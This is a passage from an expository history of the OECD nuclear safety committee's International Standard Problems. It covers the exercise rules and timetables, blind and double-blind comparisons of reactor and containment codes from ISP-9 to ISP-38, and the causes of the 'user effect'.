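Comparing results from teams that ran the same version of a code helps separate the analyst's effect from the code's. Suppose four teams run the same version and calculate peak cladding temperatures of 850, 900, 960 and 1,010 °C, and a fifth team gets 930 °C from another code. The first four results span 160 °C although the equations are identical, so the differences must come mainly from the teams' input decks. The fifth result falls within that range, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the second code is better, worse or much the same. If only one team had used the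 first code, the gap between its result and 930 °C would have looked like a difference between codes.

A second workshop follows within two months of the preliminary report. The host presents the results, and the participants discuss what they mean and how well the exercise was organised. Revision 4 encourages the developers of each major code to meet with its users beforehand and report their conclusions to the workshop.

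Participants can start further analysis as soon as they submit their official calculations. They change one thing at a time, such as the time step, the nodalization or a code option, to find the cause of a large error. Comparing results with the measurements does no harm at this stage, because the official submission stays on record and the new results go into an appendix. If enough institutions do this work, they can ask for a third workshop, with its own specified quantities and plots.

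### Review and timetable

All the participants review the final report before it goes to peer review. The host suggests reviewers, who should, if possible, not have taken part in the exercise. The working group's secretary chooses among them and appoints a review coordinator and a quality assurance reviewer. After the host has revised the report, the whole working group comments on it. The host signs the last draft as author, the review coordinator signs for the science, and the quality assurance reviewer and the working group's chair also sign. The report then goes through the Programme Review Group to the committee.

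| Step | Time allowed | Latest month after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and first workshop | 6 months from committee approval | 6 |
| Participants submit calculations | 6 months from first workshop | 12 |
| Preliminary comparison report | 6 months from submission | 18 |
| Second workshop | 2 months from preliminary report | 20 |
| Peer review and report to the committee | 2 years from committee approval | 24 |
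| Final document | 2 months from approval of the results | 26 or later |

The timetable is tight and slightly inconsistent. The text allows up to six months for the specification and two more for the workshop, but the accompanying chart puts both within six months. A host that took all eight months would leave only two for peer review and the working group's discussion. The committee meets only twice a year, around June and December, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operating Plan and Guidelines for the Nuclear Energy Agency Committee* (2021). A report that just misses the meeting two years after approval therefore waits about six months.

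Most of the 1970s exercises took less than two years, although ISP-4 took twenty-eight months. The comparison is rough because Karwat's dates for them may not start from the committee's approval.

### What "double-blind" means

Revision 4 distinguishes only blind and open exercises, but some older exercises are called "double-blind". This usually means that the analysts know neither the result of the test nor the results of earlier tests in the same facility.

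Karwat does not define "double-blind", but his labels fit this meaning. He calls ISP-13 simply "blind"; it was a blind prediction of a test in LOFT, which had already supplied three exercises. He marks ISP-15 as double-blind, and its Swedish rig, FIX-II, was new to the series. ISP-33 also used a new rig, PACTEL in Finland, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* lists it with double-blind calculations before the test and open ones after it. *ISP33 standard problem on the PACTEL facility* notes that ISP-33 was also the first exercise on the Soviet-designed VVER type of reactor.

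Data from an earlier test on the same rig help an analyst greatly, because any rig loses heat through its walls, leaks a little between its parts and resists flow in ways that the drawings do not fully show. The analyst can adjust the input deck until it reproduces these effects in the earlier test, then use the adjusted deck to predict the new one. This is legitimate, but it cannot be done for a severe loss of coolant in a power station, where there is no earlier accident to adjust to. In this respect a double-blind exercise more closely resembles a safety analysis.

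It also makes the analysts depend entirely on the specification. In ISP-15, seven institutions from seven countries submitted predictions, and some of their errors came from using the wrong initial conditions. The participants also questioned the initial data, and Karwat records that the question was never resolved. Without another test from the rig to check against, it is hard to tell whether the host or the analyst made the mistake.

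### Who pays, and what participants gain or risk

Revision 4 warns that an ISP takes "a considerable expenditure of resources" but sets up no fund to cover it. The 2003 survey had asked what support participants should provide, but the new rules have no section on this, and the proposal sheet has only a line for financing "if relevant". Under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2021 plan, the committee's approval of any activity implies that the participating countries have committed the resources for it. In effect, each institution pays for its own analysts and computers, and the host also prepares the specification and the comparison report.

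The experiment may have cost far more than the exercise. Groups of countries share the cost of many experiments through joint research projects. Each project has its own legal agreement, and its members normally control the data for up to three years after it ends. The committee encourages these projects to pass on general results for use in ISPs. Companies may take part in the committee's activities, but a government body, research institute or independent technical organisation should lead those activities, to keep the results free of commercial interests.

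In return for their spending, participants get detailed data, the developers' attention and a chance to find their own mistakes before a regulator does. Karwat also lists better skills, more experience and the opportunity to demonstrate competence as benefits. The University of Pisa's calculation for the open phase of ISP-33 is an example of using that opportunity. *OECD/CSNI ISP 33* describes a comparison of about forty calculated curves with measurements as a test of both the code and the team that ran it, and as relevant to showing that the team can assess the safety margins of existing plants.

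This transparency is also a risk to participants. The comparison report lists each participant's code, modelling features and assumed conditions, so a reader can see who made which choices. A poor prediction can embarrass an institution that advises a regulator, or the developer of the code it used, even if the cause was a typing error in the input deck. Open exercises carry less of this risk.

### What the rules leave out

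Revision 4 does not set a pass mark, prescribe a formula for measuring the distance between calculation and measurement, or provide for a ranking. This is sensible, because an acceptable error depends on the use of the code. An error of 50 °C in the cladding temperature matters much more if the calculated peak is just below the legal limit than if it is 400 °C below it. One experiment would also be weak evidence for approving a code for a whole plant. A pass mark would probably keep away the inexperienced teams whom the exercises are partly meant to train, and tempt the others to adjust their decks to the scoring.

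As a result, verdicts stay vague. Karwat's summary records that the participants in ISP-12 calculated the pressure with "reasonable accuracy" and that the results of ISP-16 were "satisfactory". Readers cannot check these judgements or use them to compare exercises, and Revision 4 would still allow a host to write the same today. The rules could have required an agreed measure of error without setting a threshold.

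Revision 4 also does not explain how the host should keep the data secret or show that nobody has seen them. It has no rule for late submissions, which the organisers of ISP-13 accepted and treated as open calculations. It does not bar the host from submitting its own calculation, or require the final report to name institutions that signed up and then dropped out. Leaving them out could bias the results, since a team that suspects its calculation is poor has the most reason to withdraw.

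Revision 4 is probably still in force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of committee reports includes no newer version from 2015 to early 2026, though there could have been a revision in the decade after 2004. The 2021 plan has the same approval route as the 2004 rules, from the activity proposal sheet through the Programme Review Group to the committee.

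## 1980–1989: predicting whole cooling systems, containments and one real plant event

In March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. Water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core dried out and melted. The opening was much smaller than the pipe breaks that analysts had mostly been calculating. A valve had also stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in August 1974. During the Three Mile Island inquiry, Ross, who directed a task force at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent out the manufacturer's report on Beznau along with a report on a broken tube at Doel-2 in Belgium. The Doel-2 event later became ISP-20.

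In a large break, violent flow mixes the water with steam. After a small break, the flow slows down and gravity separates them, so steam collects at the top of the reactor vessel and in the steam generators. There, the reactor's water runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them, known as the secondary side. The core stays cool as long as boiling water covers it, even if the system has lost much of its water. With the same amount left, it can overheat if the water is in the wrong place. Rising steam can hold water up in the steam generator tubes, and a plug of water can sit in the loop seal, the U-shaped stretch of pipe before each pump. The plug keeps the core's steam from reaching the break, and the trapped steam pushes the water level in the core down until the plug clears. dePasquale's *ROSA-IV, LSTF 5% Cold Leg Break Analysis Using the RELAP5/Mod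 2 Code* lists natural circulation and the water held up in the steam generators among the main phenomena of a small break.

For a small break, predicting where the water is matters more than predicting how fast it leaves. Many codes in 1980 treated the steam and water in each volume as evenly mixed. Analysts could switch on options that let steam rise through the water in some volumes or slip past it at some junctions, but they had to decide where to use them.

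The table below lists the resulting exercises on cooling systems and containments, along with those on larger breaks. It is compiled from Karwat's summary for the NEA.

| Exercise | Ran | Experiment or event | Institutions (countries) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-9 | 1980–81 | LOFT L3-1, small break | 11 (9) | Blind requested |
| ISP-10 | Dec 1979–May 1981 | PKL K9, refill and reflood | 5 (5) | After the test |
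| ISP-11 | 1981–82 | LOFT L3-6/L8-1, small break | 14 (9) | Open |
| CASP 2 | Apr 1980–May 1982 | Water-line break, model containment | 12 (11) | Open |
| ISP-12 | July 1981–Apr 1982 | ROSA-III, 5% break | 8 (5) | Open |
| CASP 3 | Jan–Oct 1982 | Two-room steel vessel | 8 (8) | Open |
| ISP-13 | 1982–83 | LOFT L2-5, large break | 11 (9) | Blind and open |
| ISP-15 | Mar 1983–June 1984 | FIX-II, medium break | 7 (7) | Double-blind |
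| ISP-17 | June 1983–Aug 1984 | Marviken containment | 4 (4) | Not stated |
| ISP-16 | Nov 1983–June 1985 | HDR containment, steam line | 10 (7) | Open |
| ISP-18 | Nov 1983–Dec 1985 | LOBI A2-81, 1% break | 25 (12) | Blind |
| ISP-20 | June 1986–Dec 1987 | Doel-2 tube rupture | 8 (5) | Open |
| ISP-23 | May 1987–June 1989 | HDR containment, large pipe | 15 (not stated) | Blind |
| ISP-21 | July 1988–Nov 1989 | PIPER-ONE, small break | 5 (4) | Blind |

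### ISP-9: a good pressure curve and a poor break flow

LOFT had its nuclear core by November 1979. For test L3-1, the operators ran the reactor at 48.9 megawatts, shut it down, and two seconds later opened a hole of about two square centimetres, equivalent to a 2.5% break in a main pipe of a commercial plant. Eleven institutions submitted thirteen calculations made with seven codes. *International Standard Problem 9 (LOFT Test L3-1) Preliminary Comparison Report* (Peterson, Polk and Sellars, 1981) compared the calculations with the data.

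Most of the calculated pressures followed the measurement for the first 300 seconds. At about that time the water level fell below the break and steam began to escape instead of water, so the pressure dropped faster. At 7 MPa a kilogram of steam takes up about twenty times as much room as a kilogram of water, so even if the mass flow drops to an eighth, the volume leaving each second rises two and a half times. Several participants calculated this change accurately and matched the pressure for most of the test. Those who missed it ended with pressures that were too high.

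The break flows agreed much less well. The calculated flows started between 12 and 23 kilograms per second, against a measured value of about 18. The measurement was doubtful because it fell to 13 and then rose to 15, and Peterson and colleagues blamed the rise on the measuring technique.

A calculation can have the wrong break flow and the right pressure because pressure depends on a balance of volumes. Water that leaves makes room, and the pressure holds only if new steam fills that room. Making the steam takes heat. Once the water is at its boiling point, and while the break passes water only, the pressure stays constant if:

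Q_core − Q_SG = W · h_fg · v_f / (v_g − v_f)

Q_core is the heat from the core, Q_SG is the heat the steam generators remove, and W is the break flow. h_fg is the heat needed to boil one kilogram of water, and v_f and v_g are the volumes of one kilogram of water and of steam. If the left side is smaller than the right, the pressure falls.

If the true break flow is 15 kilograms per second at 7 MPa, the right side is about 1.17 megawatts. If an analyst calculates 18 kilograms per second instead, it becomes 1.40 megawatts and the calculated pressure should fall too fast. But if the same calculation also removes 0.23 megawatts too little heat through the steam generators, the left side grows by the same amount and the pressure curve is still correct. That heat-removal error is less than half a percent of LOFT's full power. After 300 seconds, though, the calculated system would have lost 900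 kilograms too much water, roughly a sixth of everything LOFT held. This would not be visible in the pressure curve, even though the core might be about to dry out.

Something like this may have happened in ISP-9. For the first 700 seconds, most participants calculated too high a pressure on the secondary side, so in their calculations the water there was too hot and took up too little heat from the reactor. This would have hidden an overestimated break flow. However, Peterson and colleagues did not diagnose individual submissions. Some of the calculated break flows were too low, so other errors must have cancelled too.

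The errors in the amount and position of the water also affected other results. The pipe between the pumps and the reactor vessel began to fill with steam earlier than anyone had calculated. Four institutions calculated that the pipe refilled with water after the accumulators discharged, but it did not refill in the test. The measured cladding temperature stayed close to the boiling point throughout, but the core heated up in four of the thirteen calculations. One of these came from the British establishment at Winfrith, which calculated the highest system pressure, so its accumulators came on about 200 seconds late. The upper part of its core dried out at 575 seconds and did not cool until 880 seconds, when its hottest rod had reached 1,054 K (about 780 °C). The late accumulators are a likely cause, because the core recovered soon after they came on.

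Britain's Nuclear Power Company submitted two calculations with the same code. The predicted start of the accumulators was about 200 seconds late with a discharge factor of 0.9 and about 100 seconds late with a factor of 1.0. The company had also changed its model of the broken pipe from an even mixture to separated steam and water, so the factor alone may not explain the difference.

Leaks in the test system and doubts about whether the predictions were blind weaken ISP-9 as evidence. After the test, the experimenters found two leaks inside the system, one of them through a valve that had not closed fully. They estimated that the valve leak lowered the pressure by about 0.4 MPa at 500 seconds, which they considered small. According to the NEA's summary, the organisers requested blind predictions, and the exercise took place in 1980–81. But the experimenters had published their data in January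 1980, so some participants could have seen the results before making their predictions.

The calculations also covered different lengths of time. The team from Pisa had only just acquired its code and stopped at 80 seconds, while GRS went on to 2,400 seconds. A British team needed about 63 seconds of computing for each second of the accident and stopped at 250 seconds, before the water level in the test had reached the break.

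In ISP-11, on another LOFT small break, all the participants had the measurements. Most calculated the system pressure accurately and got roughly the right time for when the rods cooled, using a variety of discharge factors. The calculated secondary-side pressure was still wrong, as before.

### ISP-13: heating up and rewetting

ISP-13 used another large-break test. In June 1982 the LOFT operators ran the reactor at 36 megawatts, opened both ends of a main pipe and switched off the pumps within a second. They delayed the injection pumps until 24 and 37 seconds to imitate a plant that has lost outside power and is waiting for its diesel generators. The accumulators began to discharge at 16.8 seconds, and the cladding reached its peak of 1,077 K (804 °C) at 28.5 seconds.

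Burtt and Crowton (1983), in *International Standard Problem 13 (LOFT Experiment L2-5) Preliminary Comparison Report*, counted a calculation as blind if the team had submitted its model before the test. This rule fixed the nodalization and code options but let teams enter the measured starting state. Eight calculations qualified, and the organisers treated four others as open. Even so, participants started from different secondary-side pressures, which made that part of the comparison hard to interpret.

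The calculations reproduced the rate at which the rods heated up, but their times for the peak temperature were far off. The five blind calculations that gave a peak time ranged from 10 to 50 seconds. The closest, from the Central Electricity Research Laboratories in Britain, put the peak at 24 seconds but 78 K too high. The 10-second value, from GRS, is less bad than it looks, because that calculation ended at 28.8 seconds and could not have shown a peak after that. Three open calculations gave 5, 38 and 50 seconds, so seeing the data did not help here either. None of the calculations properly predicted when the rods would become wet again.

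The heating of a rod is easier to calculate than its rewetting. A dry rod loses little heat, so its temperature depends mainly on the energy already in the fuel and on the decay heat, both of which analysts know fairly well. Rewetting depends on when water reaches that height in the core, how much emergency water gets past the rising steam, and how cool the metal must be before water can touch it. An error in calculating any earlier part of the accident can shift the predicted rewetting time. ISP-10, on refill and reflood in the PKL rig, had already shown this difficulty. The five participating institutions calculated the overall movement of water satisfactorily but had trouble with the quench front, the droplets and the local heat transfer. They also slightly underestimated the highest temperatures, which is an error on the unsafe side. The measurements varied a good deal from rod to rod,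 so some of the disagreement may not have come from the codes.

The calculated flows from the two broken ends again agreed quite well with the measurements at any one moment, but nearly every blind calculation overestimated the total water lost. The calculation from Studsvik in Sweden was about 50% too high by 30 seconds. The discharge factors do not explain the differences in error. Studsvik used 0.87, while the British laboratories used 0.875 and the French Atomic Energy Commission 1.0. A Japanese team with the lowest factor, 0.6, underestimated the loss for nine seconds and then overestimated it.

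The French calculation's pressures in the two pipes on the cold side of the reactor were extremely close to the data. On the hot side of the broken loop, however, its pressure at first dropped to 5 MPa below those in the other calculations, while in the upper part of the vessel it was clearly higher than theirs. Burtt and Crowton left the explanation for a later report. Analysts have since used this test, L2-5, to try out methods for stating uncertainty.

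Two other exercises in this period dealt with fuel rods. ISP-14 covered the swelling and bursting of heated rods, but the codes could not calculate local temperatures accurately enough to predict where the cladding would fail. ISP-19 studied the same problem with nuclear fuel in the French PHEBUS facility. Its participants discussed difficulties including the user effect and the accuracy of the temperature readings.

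### ISP-18: twenty-five institutions, one test

No exercise of the decade drew more participants than ISP-18. It used LOBI, a test rig at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. LOBI had 64 full-length, electrically heated rods and 1/712 of the volume of a commercial plant, and its owners had recently rebuilt it to study small breaks. Jacobs and Vansoor made their calculation after the test but call it "double blind" in *Double Blind Post-Test Prediction for LOBI-MOD2 Small Break Experiment A2-81*. The term fits its usual meaning here because they had no earlier small-break experiment in the rebuilt rig to adjust their model to.

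Most participants predicted the overall course of the accident well but were less accurate on the distribution of the remaining water, which determines whether a core stays covered. They commonly had trouble predicting how the loop seal cleared, how water and steam formed layers in pipes and vessels, and what happened when cold emergency water met steam. The organisers also complained of excessive computing times. Because there were so many submissions, the organisers could compare teams that had run the same version of the same code, and they found that users had a large influence on the results. They concluded that analysts needed detailed guidelines.

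D'Auria writes in *OECD CSNI ISP 18* that the University of Pisa's blind calculation with RELAP4 came so close to the data that people asked whether the team had known the experiment beforehand. He maintains that it had not. The result cannot show whether he is right, because a team that had seen the data could have submitted the same calculation. Luck is a reasonable explanation, since one of more than two dozen calculations had to come closest, and errors in calculating a small break can cancel in many ways. *OECD/NEA/CSNI ISP 18* documents a second blind calculation by the university, made with the newer RELAP5. Comparing the two would reveal more about the team's skill than the first result alone.

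Even the descriptions of the test differ. In Karwat's summary, the high-pressure injection pumps worked in part, while both Pisa abstracts describe a test without them. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's data sheet, the experimenters ran a counterpart test, A1-82, in the same way except that they injected water into the hot side of the intact loop, which is consistent with either version.

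### Three rigs for boiling water reactors

In a boiling water reactor, water boils in the core, and pumps recirculate it through pipes outside the vessel or through nozzles inside it. Three exercises dealt with breaks in these recirculation lines.

ISP-12 used the Japanese ROSA-III rig, which had 1/437 of the volume of the plant it modelled. Participants had the test data when they made their calculations. They calculated the pressure with reasonable accuracy until the automatic system opened valves to reduce it. Their calculated break flows were very uncertain. Their rod temperatures depended closely on the calculated core water level, which depended on how well they had modelled the recirculation pumps.

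In ISP-15, on the FIX-II rig, participants predicted the order of events well but overestimated how long the rods stayed dry. Several then corrected input errors, changed the discharge factor or redrew the volumes in their models, and submitted new calculations to fit the measurements better.

ISP-21 used PIPER-ONE in Pisa, the smallest of the three at 1/2,200 by volume. Its 16 heated rods could supply only about a fifth of the correctly scaled power, which is enough for decay heat but not for the start of an accident, when the reactor is still at power or has only just shut down. The rig also lost much heat through its walls. The five institutions predicted the rise of the water level and a late recovery of pressure reasonably well. They did less well on how fast the pressure fell, whether the rods dried out, and how warm and cold layers formed in the water. The organisers judged the results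 qualitatively in tables, one phenomenon at a time, which makes it easier to see what a code can do than a single word such as "satisfactory".

### Doel-2: an accident at a real plant

On 25 June 1979, one of the 3,260 tubes in a steam generator broke at Doel-2, a Belgian plant of 392 megawatts electrical. The reactor had shut down earlier, and the operators were heating the plant up again. Water at 15.5 MPa began to leak into the secondary side at about 15 kilograms per second. Radioactive water that leaks this way can bypass the containment building, because the secondary side can release steam to the open air. The operators have to equalize the primary and secondary pressures, so the pressure and water level in the damaged steam generator are among the most important quantities to calculate.

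In ISP-20, analysts were asked to reconstruct the event, knowing what had happened. D'Auria (1987), in *OECD/CSNI ISP 20*, explains that the exercise was attractive because the accident took place in a full-size plant, so the data did not have to be scaled up to a reactor. Tractebel, the Belgian engineering company that ran the exercise with help from GRS, could not share the plant's proprietary drawings, so it gave participants the data in coded form, based on an existing RELAP5 input deck. Stubbe (1986), in *Assessment Study of RELAP-5 MOD-2 Cycle 36.01*, had already analyzed the same incident with that code, and he later co-wrote the exercise's report.

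Eight institutions from five countries took part, all starting from a shared input deck with the same geometry, which should have reduced the spread in their results. Results for the reactor side were acceptable, but those for the steam generators scattered widely, which Karwat's summary attributes to users' changes to the deck. Some changes were probably reasonable, since analysts had to fill in what the plant had not recorded, including the opening of steam relief valves and the state of the feedwater controls. The agreement on the reactor side is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had largely inherited that part of the model from one team.

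The plant data could not show which changes were right. Recorded times were uncertain by two minutes, and some records were shifted by twenty minutes against others. A leak at the initial rate would pass 18 tonnes of water in that time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's data sheet gives a tolerance of 3% for the steam generator's pressure and 16% for its water level, the quantity on which the analysts disagreed most.

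The organisers concluded that the exercise gave only a qualitative indication of whether the codes' models scale up to a full-size plant. They accepted a coded deck as a fair substitute for secret drawings if somebody has checked it, for instance against the plant's commissioning tests. They also wanted more exercises on real events, but only at plants with high-quality recording systems.

### Containments up to ISP-23

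The second containment problem again used the Battelle Institute's model building in Frankfurt, but this time hot water rather than steam escaped into a branched set of six rooms. Nguyen and Winkler (1982) compared the calculations for GRS in *Comparison Report on OECD-CSNI Containment Standard Problem No. 2*. The calculations were about as far from the measurements as those in an earlier blind German exercise on the same experiment. This is stronger evidence than the first containment problem gave that seeing the measurements beforehand did not help much. The results were again most sensitive to the resistance of the openings between rooms and the amount of water carried through them. The experiment was also flawed, because water in the discharge pipe was unevenly heated and the first water to escape carried less energy than it should have.

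The third problem, at Lucas Heights in Australia, used a steel vessel of only 1.8 cubic metres with two rooms. It had about seven times as much wall per unit of volume as a commercial containment, and heat passed through the thin plate between the rooms. The participants disagreed about whether the exercise had been worthwhile.

Two disused power plants allowed tests closer to full size. ISP-17 used the Swedish plant at Marviken, where steam from a break passes through pipes into a pool of water that condenses it. Four institutions calculated the pressures well with models divided into only a few volumes, but they underestimated the heat lost to the walls. The exercise left out the later stage, when steam condenses in irregular bursts. ISP-16 and ISP-23 used the German HDR building, which is 50 metres high and has some 70 rooms in its lower part. Its volume is 11,000 cubic metres, about a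 sixth of that of a commercial containment.

ISP-16 was open and its results were "satisfactory", although some sensors in the discharge pipe had failed and left the steam supply uncertain. ISP-23, in the same building, was blind. Fifteen institutions predicted the effects of a large pipe break. Their predicted room pressures, and the pressure differences between rooms, varied considerably in the first seconds. These pressures depended heavily on how much water stayed in the room with the break and how much left with the steam. Predictions of the long-term pressure were good. Comparing the two exercises gives little evidence that the open format made the codes look better, because the breaks were different and more institutions took part in ISP-23.

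Karwat, who wrote the report on ISP-23, found the user effect clearly visible and related the quality of the predictions to each team's earlier experience with similar tasks. This is plausible, because an experienced team has already learned which openings and walls matter. But the effect of experience is hard to separate from the quality of the codes. The participants used sixteen codes between them, so few teams can have shared one, and a team with long experience has often been improving its own code during that time. In *The Contribution of International Standard Problem Activities to Containment Code Validation*, Karwat counts more than 25 codes in eight containment problems over ten years, some of them under the European Commission.

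The participants in ISP-23 saw no need for another containment exercise on loss-of-coolant accidents. They recommended reviewing the earlier ones and wanted future exercises to address severe accidents, using tracer gases to show how gas spreads through a building.

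## 1987–1998: why analysts with the same code disagreed

Since ISP-6, organisers had seen analysts submit different answers after running the same code on the same problem. ISP-18 made this hard to overlook because so many teams used the same version of one code. D'Auria (1990), in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, described the problem to a task group of the committee in Paris. According to the University of Pisa's record of the paper, this was the origin of the term "user effect". Karwat uses the term for ISP-6, which ended in 1978, but he wrote more than twenty years later.

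The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines the user effect as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications for a given plant or facility. This covers both a typing error and an experienced engineer's deliberate correction for a known weakness in the code. Strictly, it also covers different results from two teams who made identical choices but used different computers, although the report elsewhere lists computers and compilers as a separate cause of error. Aksan (1993), in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*, had already warned that some differences labelled as user effects have other causes.

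Six exercises on cooling systems provide most of the evidence from this period. The table is compiled from Karwat's summary for the NEA.

| Exercise | Ran | Facility and experiment | Institutions (countries) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-22 | Nov 1987–July 1991 | SPES, Italy: total loss of feedwater | 17 (14) | Blind, then open |
| ISP-25 | June 1988–Nov 1989 | ACHILLES, UK: reflood driven by nitrogen | 7 (5) | Blind, then open |
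| ISP-26 | Mar 1989–mid-1991 | LSTF, Japan: 5% break | 18 (15) | Open |
| ISP-27 | June 1990–July 1992 | BETHSY, France: two-inch break | 25 (19) | Blind, then open |
| ISP-33 | Feb 1992–Sept 1993 | PACTEL, Finland: stepwise loss of water | 15 (12) | Double-blind, then open |
| ISP-38 | Sept 1995–May 1997 | BETHSY, France: loss of cooling during shutdown | 24 submissions (17) | Open |

Karwat describes the disagreements with words such as "wide" and "large" and gives no range of cladding temperatures for any of the six. His summary is good evidence that users of the same code version disagreed substantially, but it does not show whether the typical gap was 30 degrees or 300.

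### Three blind exercises

In the ISP-22 experiment, the steam generators lost all their feedwater, the secondary-side water they boil to cool the reactor's own water. Once they boiled dry, this cooling stopped. The pressure in the reactor system rose, a relief valve opened, and the system lost water until the heated rods dried out. Emergency feedwater later restored the cooling, and water drained back into the system from the pressurizer, the tank that controls its pressure.

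Seventeen institutions predicted this test blind, and their predictions differed considerably from the measurements. They generally failed to predict the flow after the emergency feedwater arrived. Steam from the core then rises into the steam generator tubes, condenses, and runs back towards the core against the rising steam. RELAP4, which some teams used, was also poorly suited to calculating the effect of cold feedwater entering a hot steam generator, because it assumes thermal equilibrium.

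Some of the scatter probably came from the specification, because the organisers had not described the rig's heat losses well before the exercise began. SPES was as tall as the 2,775-megawatt plant it modelled but had 1/427 of its volume, so each litre of water touched about 21 times as much wall as in the plant. At that scale, the plant's full power corresponds to 6.5 megawatts, and its decay heat an hour after shutdown to roughly 65 kilowatts. If one analyst assumes a heat loss of 20 kilowatts and another assumes none, they disagree about nearly a third of the heat the steam generators have to remove. This would count as a user effect because both analysts used the same code and specification, but better information from the host would have prevented it.

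This explanation is much weaker for ISP-27, because its rig, BETHSY at Grenoble, had external heaters to control heat losses. BETHSY modelled a French three-loop plant of 900 megawatts electrical at 1/100 of its volume, with 428 heated rods. The experimenters opened the equivalent of a two-inch break and left the high-pressure injection pumps off. After a break this small, the core can become uncovered while the pressure is still too high for the accumulators and the low-pressure pumps to deliver water. Operators respond by opening steam valves on the secondary side, which cools the steam generators. Steam from the core then condenses faster in their tubes, and the reactor pressure falls. In the test, the operators opened the valves late.

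The teams predicted all the important trends, and some calculated the overall behaviour well. They had trouble predicting the break flow, although they knew the characteristics of the nozzle, and generally underestimated the heat transfer in the core as the water boiled away. How well they predicted the fall in reactor pressure depended on how well they had modelled the secondary side. Results varied widely among users of the same code, particularly RELAP5/MOD2.

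ISP-27 had more blind participants than any of the other five, and this alone makes its scatter look worse. The gap between the highest and lowest results tends to grow with the number of teams, even if all the teams are equally skilled. If the results follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.7 standard deviations for seven teams and 3.9 for twenty-five, which is nearly 50% wider. Comparing the extremes of ISP-25 and ISP-27 would therefore exaggerate the scatter in ISP-27.

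ISP-25 had only seven blind participants, but their predictions varied widely, even among teams using similar versions of the same code. It was a separate effects test of what happens after an accumulator has emptied its water into the reactor. The compressed nitrogen behind the water follows it into the pipes, raises the pressure above the downcomer and pushes a surge of water into the core. The ACHILLES rig at Winfrith reproduced this with 69 heated rods and a vessel of nitrogen in place of the empty accumulator.

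In ISP-25, the participants generally predicted the heat transfer well during the first surge but overpredicted it later, possibly because of abnormal oscillations in the flow at the bottom of the core. Nitrogen is a problem for a system code because it does not condense, and formulas for steam touching cold water are wrong when gas is mixed in. Several teams partly got around this by choosing various code options. The assumed resistance to flow in the pipes was another decisive choice. Even a separate effects test like this one leaves the analyst many choices.

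### ISP-26: how small choices became large differences

The organisers of ISP-26 did the most to find what caused the scatter. The experiment used the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, the largest cooling-system model in this group, at 1/48 scale by volume. Its 1,064 heated rods could supply 10 megawatts, 14% of the correctly scaled full power. The experimenters simulated a 5% break on the cold side of the reactor, with no high-pressure injection and no outside electricity.

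All eighteen institutions had the measurements, which covered 129 quantities. Their calculations reproduced the course of the accident, in which the system emptied, the loop seals cleared, and the water level in the core dropped. But the calculated values for how far the level fell and how hot the rods became were unsatisfactory. The organisers blamed errors in the calculated distribution of the remaining water, and said that the break flow was the hardest part. Teams using the same code version got significantly different results because they had made different decisions when preparing their input decks.

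If an uncovered rod heats up at 1 °C per second and a team calculates that the water level recovers 100 seconds later than it really does, the team will overestimate the peak temperature by 100 °C, even if its formulas for the rod are perfect.

The Japanese institute then varied the inputs in its own calculations to find out why users of RELAP5/MOD2 had disagreed. The main weakness was the code's model of drag between steam and water at the junctions and at the break, combined with the nodalizations the participants had chosen.

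A code such as RELAP5 has separate equations for the motion of steam and of water. Drag links the two. In simplified form:

F = C · |v_g − v_f| · (v_g − v_f)

F is the drag per unit volume, v_g and v_f are the speeds of the steam and the water, and C depends on how the two are arranged. Steam moving as small bubbles drags on the water much more strongly than steam flowing in a layer above it. The code estimates the arrangement from the flow and the share of each volume that steam occupies. If C is too large, the steam carries water up out of the core and into the steam generators, and if C is too small, the water falls back too easily.

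The nodalization matters because the code averages the steam's share over each volume the analyst draws. Suppose a two-metre stretch of broken pipe at 7 megapascals is half full of water in the metre nearer the reactor vessel and holds only steam in the other metre. An analyst who models the stretch as one volume gets a mixture that is three-quarters steam, with a density of about 210 kilograms per cubic metre. An analyst who uses two volumes gets about 390 in the near one and 37 in the far one. If the break is in the middle, one analyst might attach it to the near volume and another to the far one. At the same speed through the opening, their calculated coolant losses would differ by about a factor of ten. Special models for layered flow reduce the error, but the analyst has to know when to switch them on.

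This example also shows why it is hard to say whether the code or the user was at fault. A rough formula for the difference between two analysts' results is:

Δy ≈ Σ (∂y/∂x_i) · Δx_i

Here y is a result such as the peak cladding temperature, the x_i are the analysts' choices, Δx_i is the difference between the two analysts on each choice, and ∂y/∂x_i is the code's sensitivity to that choice. (Nodalization is not a single number, but the idea is the same.) Two analysts with moderately different decks will agree if the sensitivities are small. If the code has a weak drag model, the same two decks can give very different answers. The Japanese study found a case where the sensitivity was large. The committee could therefore reduce the scatter either by making analysts' choices more alike or by making the code less sensitive to them.

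As a third approach, the organisers recommended that later exercises on similar accidents give participants the measured break flow as an input. Errors in the predicted break flow could then no longer distort the calculated water distribution, and any remaining error would be easier to trace. The drawback is that safety analysts have no measured break flow for a plant, so such an exercise shows less about how well the complete calculation works, though more about the rest of the code.

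Lee, Chung and Kim (1993) reused the test to assess RELAP5 for the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, in *RELAP5 Assessment Using LSTF Test Data SB-CL-18*. The committee also used it in its later study of methods for stating uncertainty.

### Eight sources of disagreement

Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke give the fullest list of causes in a study they wrote for the committee, published in January 1995. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 1998 report summarises it.

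| Source | What the analyst decides or gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Nodalization | How to represent a three-dimensional system as a network of mostly one-dimensional volumes, and how finely to divide it |
| Code options and model parameters | Which formulas to use; values for pressure losses, efficiencies and correction factors |
| System characteristics | Small leaks between parts of the system; where heat escapes |
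| Components | Data for pumps, valves and steam separators, sometimes extrapolated from small models |
| Initial and boundary conditions | Whether the calculation has settled into a steady state before the accident starts |
| Material properties | For example, the properties of the gap between fuel and cladding |
| Time step | Whether to override the code's automatic control |
| Input errors | Wrong values that the code's consistency checks miss |

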